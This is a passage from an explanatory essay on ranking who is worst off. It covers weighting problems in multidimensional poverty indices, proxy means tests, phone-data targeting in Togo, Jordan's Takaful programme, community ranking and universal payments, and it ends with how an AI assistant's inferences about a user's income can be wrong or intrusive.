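Rawls faced this problem because his primary goods include income, wealth and authority, but he thought it was manageable. His reasoning, reproduced in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006), was that better-off people often have more of every good, so how the goods are weighted matters mainly within the least advantaged group. To set the weights, he suggested taking the standpoint of a representative member of that group and asking which combination of goods it would be rational to prefer. He admitted that this relies on "intuitive estimates". The economist Kenneth Arrow replied that weighing several goods against each other is in principle as hard as comparing people's well-being, the difficulty primary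 goods were meant to avoid.

Suppose we try to do without weights and use only the order in which three people stand on each good.

| | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Ann | Ben | Cara |
| Authority | Ben | Cara | Ann |
| Opportunities | Cara | Ann | Ben |

Ann has more than Ben of two goods out of three, Ben has more than Cara of two, and Cara has more than Ann of two. If we rank each pair by who has more of most goods, each person ranks above one of the others and below the other, so nobody comes out worst off.

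Arrow's best-known theorem limits even more sophisticated rules. It is about combining voters' rankings of candidates, but it also applies if goods take the place of voters and people the place of candidates. Suppose a rule always gives a consistent ranking of three or more people, ranks a person above anyone who has less of every good, and compares any two people using only their own positions. Then a single good must decide every comparison in which people differ on it. Later work in social choice theory reached a similar conclusion about Rawls's argument, finding it compatible only with very simple and unattractive rules that give some goods vastly more influence than others. Under a rule that put income first, for example, someone with one pound more income would count as better off than someone with far more authority and opportunity.

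Weights avoid this by adding information that the order alone lacks. They work as exchange rates, like the one Ravallion criticised between a child's death and lesser troubles such as a dirt floor. Rawls's theory does not set these rates. In *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, Gibbard replaces the single index with a *partial ordering*, which ranks some prospects and leaves others unranked. A system that ranks households can also use a partial ordering.

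### Comparisons that survive a change of weights

Let *w* be the share of the total weight that goes to living standards, with each dimension's weight split equally among its indicators as before. Household C has both of A's problems and also lacks adequate cooking fuel, sanitation and housing. The deprivation scores are

$$c_A = \frac{1-w}{2} \qquad c_B = \frac{5w}{6} \qquad c_C = \frac{1-w}{2} + \frac{3w}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

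How the remaining weight is split between health and education makes no difference, because A and C each have one of the two possible deprivations in health and one of the two in education.

| Weight on living standards | A | B | C | Worst off first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 0.208 | 0.5 | C, A, B |
| 33.3% (the global index) | 0.333 | 0.278 | 0.5 | C, A, B |
| 37.5% | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.5 | C, then A and B level |
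| 50% | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0.5 | C, B, A |
| 60% | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.5 | B and C level, then A |
| 70% | 0.150 | 0.583 | 0.5 | B, C, A |

C is worse off than A whenever living standards have any weight, because C has all of A's deprivations and three more. This relation is called *dominance*. Anyone who accepts the list of deprivations should accept the result. C is worse off than B if *w* is below 0.6, which covers most weightings anyone would defend. But the ranking of A and B reverses at *w* = 3/8, about four percentage points above the official weight.

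Fleurbaey proves that dominance can conflict with people's own preferences, even though it seems indisputable. Suppose supported flats differ in the number of rooms and the number of weekly visits from a support worker. The mother cares most about rooms, and the man with the chronic illness cares most about visits.

1. The mother with 2 rooms and 5 visits has more of both than the man with 1 room and 4 visits, so she is better off than he is.
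2. The man prefers 1 room and 4 visits to 5 rooms and 2 visits, so he is better off with the former.
3. The man with 5 rooms and 2 visits has more of both than the mother with 4 rooms and 1 visit, so he is better off than she is.
4. The mother prefers 4 rooms and 1 visit to 2 rooms and 5 visits.

Together, these steps imply that the mother with 2 rooms and 5 visits is better off than herself in the same flat, which is a contradiction. Unless everyone has the same tastes, a system can't both respect each person's tastes and always count someone with more of everything as better off. Fleurbaey prefers to avoid the contradiction by measuring each person against a standard bundle, such as equal numbers of rooms and visits. If the mother thinks her 2 rooms and 5 visits are as good as 2.75 of each, and the man thinks his 1 room and 4 visits are as good as 3.25 of each, he counts as better off despite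 having less of both.

That would require every applicant to put a value on hypothetical flats, which would be hard for someone living in a car. Using a list of serious deprivations reduces the problem, because people disagree less about hunger than about spare rooms, but doesn't remove it. Dominance still seems a sound first test for such a list.

### A procedure for a short list

The households suggest a procedure that an agency could build into software:

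1. Find every pair in which one household has all the other's deprivations and at least one more. Rank those pairs.
2. For the remaining pairs, compare scores across a range of weights that people could reasonably defend.
3. Report how often each household falls in the bottom group, meaning the group that the agency has room to help.
4. Leave a pair unranked if its order changes within the range.

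The second step has to cover infinitely many weightings. Azpitarte (2020) notes that researchers usually try a few, often chosen arbitrarily, and considers this inferior to a test that covers the whole range. Such a test is easy when the score is a weighted sum. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, assume only that people can agree on the lowest and highest weight for each dimension. The gap between two people's scores changes in a straight line as the weights change, so if the same person scores higher at every corner of the range, that person also scores higher everywhere inside it.

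Alkire and Nogales Carvajal (2019), in *Sensitivity Analyses in Poverty Measurement*, treat any weight from 25% to 50% per dimension as plausible for the global index. With three dimensions, that range has three corners, each with 50% on one dimension and 25% on the other two. C has the highest score at all three corners. A scores higher than B at two corners and lower at the third, so the system should put C first and leave A and B unranked relative to each other.

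People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on an order of importance, and Seth and McGillivray extend their method to that case. If the agency's trustees agree that living standards matter no more than health and no more than education, *w* can't exceed one third. A is then worse off than B under every remaining weighting.

For the third step, suppose the agency can help two households. C is always in the bottom two. If we vary the weights in steps of five percentage points, as Alkire and Nogales Carvajal do, there are 21 plausible weightings. A takes the other place in 15 of them and B in 6. A's share is therefore 71%, but it depends on how we space the weightings. If we instead vary *w* evenly from 25% to 50%, A and B each take that place half the time. A caseworker can use the count to see that a result is fragile, but the share isn't the probability that A is worse off.

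These checks matter because changing the weights can change who counts as poor without changing how many do. Rankings of regions often hold up better. In Algeria, India, Mozambique and Senegal, Alkire and Nogales Carvajal found that at least 95% of comparisons between regions stayed the same under most plausible weightings. But among the three households, raising the weight on living standards from one third to 40% brings B up to the index's cut-off and drops A to 0.30, just below it. Two households count as poor under each weighting, but only C is poor under both.

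Alkire and Nogales Carvajal measure this by taking everyone who is poor under at least one of two weightings and finding the share who are poor under both. For these three households, that share is one in three. Across 101 countries, it was usually above 65% for plausible weights, but 55% or less in about a tenth of cases. This overlap is the more relevant result for an AI system that ranks applicants, because the system is choosing people.

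A high correlation between two whole rankings can also hide changes at the bottom. *Estimating multidimensional poverty under incomplete data in North Macedonia* (2026) tested two changes to the weight of one group of indicators. The resulting rankings of municipalities had correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 with the original, but each replaced four of the ten municipalities originally ranked most deprived.

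### Choosing between households that the system cannot rank

If the agency has a second place to give, it still has to choose between A and B.

The caseworker should first look for facts that the score leaves out. For example, a deprivation score treats mild and severe undernourishment alike, so a doctor's letter about a child in household A might settle the matter. Looking for such facts is a good use of human judgement, but simply asking the caseworker to pick would bring back hidden weights. A written reason of a sentence or two would at least let a colleague check whether similar cases get similar treatment. Using a language model to choose doesn't solve this either, because it can give contradictory rankings of the same files.

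If the facts don't settle it, the agency can ask who would gain more from the specific aid it can offer. This often makes weights unnecessary. A food programme would help A but address none of B's recorded problems, while a new well would help B. The principle that the worst off come first doesn't forbid this, because nobody has shown that either household is worse off than the other.

When the gains are also too close to rank, a lottery is the fairest option left. It gives both households the same chance and doesn't require anyone to pretend that one has the stronger claim. An even draw is easier to defend than one weighted 15 to 6 in A's favour, because those odds depend on how the weightings were spaced.

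### Disadvantages that cluster

Wolff and de-Shalit (2007) argue in *Disadvantage* that we can often find the worst off without settling the weights. Wolff explained the reasoning in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges, 2006). Suppose we ask experts, journalists, policymakers and ordinary citizens for their weights, and rank people under each set. If the bottom of the ranking stays much the same, we don't need to know whose weights are right. That can happen because everyone gives similar weights, or because disadvantages *cluster*, meaning that people who do badly in one respect also do badly in many others. If they cluster, we can skip the survey and look for people with many disadvantages at once. Household C, for example, comes first under any weight on living standards below 60%.

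Wolff and de-Shalit's interviews are good evidence about which disadvantages people find important, but much weaker evidence about how often disadvantages cluster in the same person. The two conducted 98 interviews with disadvantaged people and those who work with them. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, these were open-ended conversations about what matters in life, and Wolff and de-Shalit did not seek statistically significant results. They also acknowledged that little data was available for indexing and that applying the clustering idea would take more research.

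In survey data from Mozambique, Niger and Senegal, about 95% of the people who were poor under either the official weights or a plausible alternative were poor under both. But the index counts 90% of people in Niger as poor, so changing the weights could replace few of them. In Algeria and Thailand, where about 2% and 1% of people are poor, very unequal weights cut the overlap to between 5% and 15%. Alkire and Nogales Carvajal describe the households identified as poor under the two sets of weights as almost entirely different.

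This is awkward for Wolff and de-Shalit, because their approach needs clustering most in richer countries. Wolff told Berges that the poorest countries can postpone the index problem, because so many people there fall below a basic threshold on a range of functionings and clearly need help first. The difficulty is limited, since the global index uses lines too low for a rich country and the overlap collapsed only under weights outside the plausible range. Still, a designer should check for clustering in the agency's own data before relying on it.

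Clustering is also less useful for a short list than for a whole society. Everyone on the charity's list has lost a home or is about to, so the troubles that usually come with homelessness won't help rank them. The ranking still depends on how much weight the man's illness gets against the children's overcrowding. A search for clusters can miss someone who has money, friends and a good home but one terrible problem, such as constant severe pain. A cluster can also be misleading if several indicators measure the same thing. For example, a person's unemployment, low income, lack of savings and benefit claim may all reflect the loss of one job.

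Wolff and de-Shalit argue that if nobody can say which group in a society is worst off, because each does badly on something different, that society is closer to equality than ours. They therefore want governments to *decluster* disadvantage, so that the same people don't do badly on many measures at once. This is a sensible aim for a country, but it offers little help with three applicants who may be hard to rank because all of them are in serious trouble.

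To decluster disadvantage, one needs to know how it builds up. A *corrosive disadvantage* is one that leads to others, and a *fertile functioning* is one that helps a person achieve others. Wolff's example is slum clearance in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s. Families moved into tower blocks with better heating and sanitation, but the move broke up their communities, and the isolation led to loneliness, addiction and ill health. A deprivation score based on housing would have shown only an improvement, even though losing their community was a corrosive disadvantage for these families.

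The same idea can help the charity decide what to do for the couple. If losing their home would also make them lose their jobs, preventing the eviction would protect their jobs too. That is a reason to help them soon, but it doesn't show that they are worse off today than the man in the car. A system should judge how soon people need help separately from how badly off they are. It also needs evidence that one problem causes another, since two problems may appear together in case files only because a third, such as illness, caused both.

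### Who should set the weights

Experts set most weights, and they usually make them equal. Seth and McGillivray quote the developers of an environmental index, who defended equal weights by saying that "no objective mechanism exists" for deciding what matters more. The best-known example, the UN's Human Development Index, has weighted health, education and income equally since 1990, although one early critic wanted more weight on income because it gives people a choice among many other things.

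Even when every dimension has equal weight, an indicator's weight depends on how the experts group the indicators, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. If the designers of the global poverty index had split living standards into two dimensions of three indicators each, living standards would have made up two of the four dimensions and carried half the weight. B would then have ranked as worse off than A.

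Statistical methods derive the weights from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, gives more weight to indicators that tend to rise and fall together. This means people don't have to agree on the weights, but a problem's correlation with other problems is a poor guide to how bad it is. A painful disease that is equally common among rich and poor people would get almost no weight.

A survey can set the weights by asking people what they consider necessary. The Basic Necessities Survey, which the charity ActionAid first used in Vietnam in 1997, starts with a focus group that draws up a list of items and activities. Interviewers then ask a sample of households which things on the list everyone should have and nobody should have to do without, and which the household has now. An item counts only if more than half of the respondents call it a necessity, and the percentage who do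 becomes its weight. A household's score is the total weight of the necessities it has divided by the total weight of all the necessities, so a low score means poverty. Suppose 90% choose clean water, 80% schooling, 60% a bicycle and 40% a television. The television doesn't count, and a household with schooling and a bicycle but no clean water scores (0.8 + 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6), or 61%.

This method is cheap, and local people can follow it. When researchers repeated the survey in Vietnam in 2006, men's and women's judgements of the items had a correlation of 0.99. But the percentages measure how many people call an item a necessity, not how much it hurts to go without it. Since every weight lies between 50% and 100%, no item can count for more than twice as much as another, even if one is food and the other a bicycle. Items that only a minority needs, such as a wheelchair, may get no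 weight.

People in poverty know things about it that a general survey can miss. In a study published in 2019, ATD Fourth World, an anti-poverty movement, and University of Oxford researchers brought them together with practitioners and academics in six countries. The participants identified nine dimensions of poverty, including disempowerment and mistreatment by institutions, which none of the indices described so far measures. The study is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for assigning numbers to it.

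Consulting people in poverty also comes close to Rawls's suggestion of taking the standpoint of the least advantaged. But people in poverty don't all want the same things, so an objection by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which Fleurbaey reports, applies here. If the weights reflect the preferences of a representative member of the group, anyone with unusual preferences has their situation judged by someone else's idea of a good life.

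The charity does not have to choose between these sources, because the procedure requires only a range. It could ask former residents, caseworkers and members of the public separately for weights, and use the lowest and highest answers for each dimension as its limits. A wider range leaves more pairs unranked. If one group put 65% on living standards, the system could no longer determine whether B or C was worse off. The trustees should therefore fix the range before they see the applications, so that nobody can adjust it to favour a particular household.

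## Estimating poverty from indirect signs

Every ranking so far has depended on someone having recorded the facts. The charity can collect them by asking its three applicants. A government that wants to send cash to the poorest fifth of a country often can't get them, because many people grow their own food or work informally and have no official record of their earnings. It has to estimate their poverty from *proxies*, observable signs that stand in for income.

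### From a survey to a score

The standard method is the *proxy means test*, which at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Statisticians first interview a sample of households at length about everything they consume. They also record things that a visitor could check in a few minutes, such as the roof, the number of children and whether there is a motorbike. Then they fit a regression:

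$$\ln y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is consumption per person in household *i*, *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the household's value on sign *j*, *β<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that sign, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is the part of *y<sub>i</sub>* that the signs don't explain. For the other households, staff record only the signs and use the weights to estimate consumption. Households whose estimate is below a cut-off get help.

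Suppose the regression gives a starting value of 0.60, adds 0.10 for a metal roof and 0.25 for a motorbike, and subtracts 0.08 for each child. A household with a metal roof, four children and no motorbike scores 0.38, which corresponds to $1.46 a day per person. If the cut-off is $1.50, it qualifies. With a motorbike it would score 0.63, or $1.88, and get nothing, even if the motorbike were broken.

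These weights come from data, unlike those in a poverty index, so nobody has to decide how bad it is to lack a motorbike. But somebody has already decided to judge how badly off people are by their consumption.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a programme has 200 places for 1,000 households, of which 200 are poor. It reaches 110 poor households and gives the other 90 places to households that are not poor. The exclusion error and the inclusion error are both 90 out of 200, or 45%. The two are equal whenever there are as many places as poor households, because each place given to a household that is not poor leaves one poor household without a place.

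A lottery would reach about 40 poor households, so this programme does much better than chance. Its overall accuracy is 82%, since it classifies 110 poor households and 710 others correctly, but a programme that helped nobody would be 80% accurate. Anyone deciding whether to accept such a system should ask for the two error rates instead of the overall accuracy.

Adding places lowers the exclusion error but raises the inclusion error. If the programme had 300 places and reached 140 poor households, the exclusion error would fall to 30% and the inclusion error would rise to 53%.

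Errors this large are normal, because the signs leave out so much. A regression also pulls its estimates towards the average, so the very poor look less poor than they are. If the signs explain 48% of the variation in log consumption, a household two standard deviations below average will typically get an estimate only about one standard deviation below.

*A poor means test* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) assessed several versions of the proxy means test with data from nine African countries. Standard versions helped filter out people who weren't poor but also excluded many who were, which reduced the effect on poverty. Methods that concentrate on the poor generally did better. One is quantile regression, which can fit the lower part of the distribution instead of the average.

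More powerful algorithms seem to help less. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) compares two methods of predicting household consumption in nine African countries. Ordinary regression explained a median of 41% of the variation, ranging from 12% in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, explained more in four countries and less in the other five. It was slightly worse at ranking households in all nine. A better algorithm can't detect that somebody lost their job last month if the data it uses, such as their type of roof or whether they own a motorbike, don't reflect the loss.

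### Phone records in Togo

A developer can also look for more informative signs. In April 2020 the government of Togo launched Novissi, an emergency programme that paid people about $20 a month by mobile phone during the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes, and its latest census, from 2011, didn't cover wealth. Novissi first paid informal workers around the capital. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, with help from the charity GiveDirectly, but had only enough money for 29% of the people who registered in the eligible areas.

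Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the system they built for this in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images, one for each square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, to find the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons. They then surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers in those cantons and trained a model to predict poverty from phone records. The model had around a thousand inputs, including measures of the timing of calls, the number of contacts, mobile payments and the places people called from. The researchers used the model to score every subscriber, and the programme paid the lowest scorers in the eligible cantons.

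The table gives the exclusion error of each method when it has to find the poorest 29%. The inclusion error is the same.

| Way of choosing | Rural programme, 2020 | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
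| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone model did better than any other method the government could have used at the time, though it still missed more than half of the poor. The original rule did worse than a lottery because informal workers were not especially poor. In the national simulation, paying farm workers would have worked slightly better than using a thousand phone signals, and a fresh proxy means test would have worked much better. But Togo had no such test, and its 37% figure is probably optimistic because the researchers built and evaluated the test on the same survey.

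The rural figures are weaker evidence than the national ones, which use measured consumption. A 40-minute phone call is too short to ask about 200 kinds of spending, so the researchers had no consumption data for the people in the rural column. The "true" poverty in that column is itself an estimate from a proxy means test that explains 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. An error of 53% therefore means that the phone model disagreed with another estimate, and we don't know how many of the people it missed were in fact poor.

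Much of what the model detected was geography. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.41 with the proxy means test, and a version that used only the locations of people's calls reached 0.35. The model therefore probably shares some of the weaknesses of area scores, although it distinguishes between neighbours better than a map can.

### People the phone model could not score

All these error rates apply only to people with phones. In the national survey of 2018 and 2019, 65% of people had one. In rural areas the figure was 71% for men and 33% for women. Households that gave the interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 a day per person on average, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. A phone model therefore leaves out a group that is poorer, on average, than the people it ranks.

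This also limits the fairness audit. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to exclude women than men by mistake, but they tested this on heads of households with active phones. A rural woman was less than half as likely as a rural man to have a phone, and an audit that starts with the people in the data can't detect the exclusion of people without phones.

Even people with phones dropped out before the model could select them. Applicants needed a voter card, which about 87% of adults had. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. Roughly three in ten voters therefore registered, so even an algorithm that made no mistakes would have missed most of the poor. Of the registrations, 27% matched no earlier phone activity, probably because people had bought new SIM cards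 or signed up with old ones they rarely used. For a programme like this, radio advertising and a simpler form may help the worst off more than a small gain in the model's accuracy.

Scoring people from their call records also reduces their privacy, whatever the legal limits on automated scoring. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and got consent from the people they surveyed, but they used the model to score every subscriber on the network. Call records show whom people talk to and where they go, and can sometimes reveal who they are even without names.

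### How quickly such models age

Aiken and colleagues also tested how the phone model would have performed with older data. When the model, or both the model and the phone records, came from about 18 months earlier, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14%. That loss is nearly as large as the phone model's gain over choosing by area. Of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey, 21% had not been on the network in 2019 and would have had no score. The age of the data may not explain the whole loss, because interviewers conducted the older survey in person and across the whole country, unlike the 2020 survey.

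Proxy means tests age as well, because what a motorbike says about wealth changes as motorbikes get cheaper.

Moving a model to a new place is a similar problem. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) tested models that estimate the poverty of small areas from phone and satellite data. The models scored better when the researchers split the data at random than when they held back whole districts for testing, so a developer who uses only random splits will overestimate how well a model works in a new district. The models also learned to predict a lack of assets, but that measure identified only 17 of the 25 districts that a separate poverty measure ranked as poorest, so even a perfect model of assets would have missed eight of them.

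### When cheaper is better than more accurate

The later study *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared methods directly in Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly wanted to give about $300 each to the poorest 22,000 of 106,000 households. It found that a proxy means test was the most accurate, followed by phone records and then neighbours' judgement. According to slides on the study, prepared by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues, the proxy means test found 50% of the poorest fifth and the phone model 32%, while a lottery would have found 21%. GiveDirectly says the phone method "matched survey-based methods", which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

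Whether combining phone and survey data helps seems to depend on the place. In Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that the combination identified extremely poor households better than either source alone. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports scores there of 0.68 for the phone model, 0.73 for an asset index and 0.71 for consumption, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Bangladesh, adding phone data to the proxy means test made no meaningful difference.

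But accuracy costs money that could have gone to the poor. The proxy means test in Bangladesh cost about $53,000 to set up and $1.25 for each household screened. The phone model cost about $47,000 to set up and almost nothing per household. Screening 100,000 households would cost about $178,000 with the proxy means test and $47,000 with the phone model. The extra $131,000 is well worth paying for a much better list if the budget is $5 million, but it would take nearly half of a $300,000 budget.

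Blumenstock and colleagues calculate the budget below which the phone model does more good than a proxy means test. In Bangladesh, with a typical survey cost of $4 per household, that budget is about $15 per household screened. In Togo, where the phone model was more accurate, it is $51. Across the countries they examined, the proxy means test did more good in 66 and phone records in 10, while in the other 19 the result depended on the cost of the survey.

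These results depend on how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person. The researchers assume that a dollar's value falls with the cube of the recipient's consumption, so a dollar does 27 times as much good for someone living on $1 a day as for someone living on $3. This weighting works like the prioritarian's curve. A flatter curve would make accuracy less valuable and strengthen the case for the phone model. A designer who picks the cheaper method is therefore taking a position, perhaps without noticing, on how much priority the worst off should get.

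### Jordan's cash transfers

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) examines Takaful, a cash-transfer programme in Jordan that the World Bank helps finance. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, first removes applicants who don't meet basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian head of household. It then ranks the rest using a formula with 57 indicators, modelled on the proxy means test. Successful households get between 40 and 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192).

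A car less than five years old disqualifies a household, and an older one can lower its chances. Mariam, who lives in one of the country's poorest villages, lost the benefit in 2022 and blamed the family car, which they used to fetch water and couldn't always afford to fill with diesel. The man in the charity's example would have the same trouble, since the car he lives in would count as an asset. An activist in Mariam's village registered six or seven neighbours' cars in his own name so that the neighbours could apply. Once people know that a sign counts against them, they hide it, and the sign becomes less informative.

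Using more electricity also counts against applicants. That may be a fair sign of wealth on average, but a poor family can have high bills because its flat is badly insulated or its fridge is old. In a 2020 study that Human Rights Watch cites, almost 75% of the low-to-middle-income households surveyed in Amman lived in poorly insulated flats.

The Fund says that applicants may declare expenses up to about 20% above their income, but several applicants said that the website rejected any excess. Ten said they had raised their income or lowered their expenses on the form to get it accepted. One, who had lost his job at a pharmacy, entered 300 dinars a month although it wasn't true. If the declared income is higher than the formula's estimate, the Fund ranks the household by the declared figure, so applicants who overstate their income may push their own families down the list.

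The formula also counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children. Hiba, who has a Syrian husband and three children, therefore counts as living alone. More data or better machine learning wouldn't correct this, because the Fund's rules exclude her husband and children.

The Fund replied that only a newish car or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars excludes anyone outright, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. It said it had introduced the limit on expenses because many applicants claimed high expenses and no income. People who can't apply online, it added, can use its 68 branches, 290 registration centres and mobile units. Families without a national ID could turn to a separate charity fund, although Human Rights Watch says it reaches few people and pays little. The Fund declined to publish the full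 list of indicators or their weights, saying they were for internal use and "constantly changing".

The World Bank called Takaful one of the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes in Jordan and said that technology does not replace contact between institutions and people. The Bank was helping to refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation in July 2023. It may well be right about cost, but a cheap, redistributive programme can still miss most of the poor. The International Labour Organization found that all of Jordan's social assistance together reached less than a third of officially poor households.

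Human Rights Watch based its findings on 70 interviews, 36 of them with people who had applied for Takaful, and on posts in two Facebook groups. These show how the rules go wrong but not how often, and outsiders can't check how often without the weights or error rates. Some of the anger comes from scarcity. More than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022, so even a perfect ranking would have turned away at least 280,000. But because the weights are secret, a rejected family can't tell whether the places went to poorer families or the ranking was mistaken. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees working on the whole programme.

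### Asking the neighbours

Communities can also judge which of their households are poorest. In the Bangladesh study, 12 to 25 residents of a neighbourhood met, drew a map of its households and arranged a card for each one along a string in order of wealth. They knew that the poorest 20% would receive a small payment.

The residents were worse than both the phone model and the proxy means test at finding households with low consumption. Blumenstock and colleagues say this fits earlier research, including a field experiment in Indonesia that Vivi Alatas and colleagues published in 2012. The meetings cost $2.33 per household, more than the survey. Yet people in Bangladesh were more satisfied with the community's choices and thought them fairer.

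The residents may have been judging something other than consumption. In Bangladesh they favoured widows and widowers. A 2025 analysis of the Indonesian data found that communities there chose widows, people who had been ill and households that spent more of their budget on food, and that they didn't discriminate against outsiders. A woman who has just lost her husband may be in serious trouble before her consumption falls. Choosing her is an error if only consumption matters, but if security matters too, some of the residents' apparent errors are better judgements than the survey's.

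Community ranking therefore works better when neighbours know about troubles that no survey records, or when a programme will fail unless people accept its choices. It works poorly in a large city where neighbours are strangers, and it requires people to discuss each other's poverty in public, which Anderson would presumably dislike.

### Letting people come forward

*Self-selection* relies first on people's own decisions to apply, on the theory that those who don't need help won't bother. Evidence from Togo gives this theory some support. People who tried to register consumed an estimated $1.45 a day, compared with $1.62 for everyone surveyed. Among people who had a voter card and completed registration, the phone model identified 61% of the poor, compared with 47% in the whole survey.

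Using the effort of applying to screen out the better off works only if applying is harder for them than for the poor. A queue for plain food might deter the rich, but digital forms often have the opposite effect, because a slow website deters people with bad phones. Misha'al, a Jordanian applicant, couldn't load the website on his phone. He paid 2 dinars for a bus to a shop and 3 for its help with the form, then another 3.5 to withdraw his first payment. Aseel, a factory worker who helps others apply, said that those who need the money are "the people who really don't know how [to apply]".

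### Paying everyone

Universal benefits need no estimate of poverty. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace Takaful with benefits for everyone in broad categories, such as children, disabled people and old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost just under 1% of national income in its first year and slightly over 2% by 2035. The World Bank answers that targeting is among the most cost-effective options for governments with little money.

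Suppose the programme with 1,000 households has $20,000. If it pays everyone, each household gets $20, so the 200 poor households receive $4,000 in total. If it uses the proxy means test to choose 200 households, each gets $100. Of these, 110 are poor, so poor households receive $11,000 in total, but the other 90 poor households get nothing.

A utilitarian or a moderate prioritarian will usually prefer the test. Aiken and colleagues found that every method they simulated for Togo did more good than equal payments to all, provided that the programme chose the right number of recipients. Leximin can favour the universal payment instead. If the poorest household is among the 90, it gets nothing under the test but $20 under a universal payment. The more absolute the priority given to the worst off, the harder it is to justify a method that misses 45% of them.

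Universal payments also look better when most people are poor. In the phone survey of Togo's 100 poorest cantons, an estimated 76% of people lived on less than $1.90 a day. With that as the poverty line, paying every subscriber there would have an inclusion error of only 24% and no exclusion error among subscribers, and it would not require a model. But with the same budget, each person would get less than a third as much as under targeted payments.

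## When an estimate becomes profiling or stereotyping

The phone model in Togo estimated people's poverty from their call records, and a language model can draw similar conclusions from a few sentences of conversation. Any attentive adviser would draw some of these conclusions, but others are insulting or illegal.

### Stated facts, inferred facts and what the system does with them

If someone asks an assistant for help with a household budget, the assistant can do four different things, all of which people often call profiling.

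| What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|
| Uses a stated fact | The user writes that they lost their job and have £20 until Friday, and the assistant plans around £20. |
| Infers an unstated fact from the user's situation | The user asks whether they can pay a gas bill in instalments, and the assistant concludes that they are short of money. |
| Infers an unstated fact from group membership | The user writes like a recent immigrant, and the assistant concludes that they are short of money. |
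| Acts on an inference | The assistant leaves savings accounts out of its answer. |

Users normally want the system to use a fact they have stated, and ignoring it would be worse. The problem arises when the fact is used in another context, for example if the company tells a lender about the lost job. European law restricts this through *purpose limitation*, a rule that an organisation can't collect personal data for one purpose and reuse it for an incompatible one.

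Inferences are harder to judge because people often don't know what they have given away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments, each of which let a language model infer one of eight attributes, such as income, age or occupation. Participants did little better than chance at guessing which one. The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked people to rewrite the comment to hide it from a model, but only 28% of the rewrites worked. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective, while making the text vaguer worked better. The comments were synthetic, and the researchers chose them because models could infer something from them, so the study doesn't show how often real messages reveal a person's income. It still weakens the argument that people agree to an inference by writing the text it is based on.

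Inferring that someone is short of money can be considerate, as when a friend hears a question about a gas bill and mentions a hardship fund. The main difference between an inference and a stated fact is that users can't correct an inference they don't know about.

An inference from group membership reaches the same conclusion from different evidence. In a debate about statistical evidence in court, the philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed asking whether the evidence would probably have been different if the fact had been different. If the user had plenty of money, they probably wouldn't have asked about instalments, but they would still write the same English. The test separates cues that depend on someone's circumstances from cues they would show regardless, though only as a matter of degree, since some well-off people like to spread their payments.

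Acting on an estimate needs its own justification, even when the estimate is good. If an AI system wrongly guesses that a user is poor and mentions hardship funds, the user spends a few seconds reading a sentence they don't need. Leaving out savings accounts because of the same guess is worse, because the user can't see what is missing.

### How often a cue is wrong

Suppose 15% of an assistant's users are on low incomes, and a cue such as asking for the cheapest option appears in 60% of their messages and 30% of other people's. If 1,000 users send one message each, the results are:

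| | Low income | Not low income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 90 | 255 | 345 |
| No cue | 60 | 595 | 655 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The chance that someone who shows the cue is on a low income is

$$P(\text{low}\mid\text{cue}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.15}{0.60 \times 0.15 + 0.30 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.09}{0.345} \approx 0.26$$

The cue is twice as common among low-income users as among others, yet a system that acts on it is wrong about 255 of the 345 people it flags, an inclusion error of 74%. It also misses 60 of the 150 low-income users, an exclusion error of 40%.

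The cue does so badly because most users are not on low incomes, so even a cue that is fairly uncommon among them produces many false alarms. To be right more often than wrong, a system would need a cue at least 5.7 times as common among low-income users as among others. If the cue still appeared in 60% of low-income users' messages, it could appear in no more than about 10% of everyone else's.

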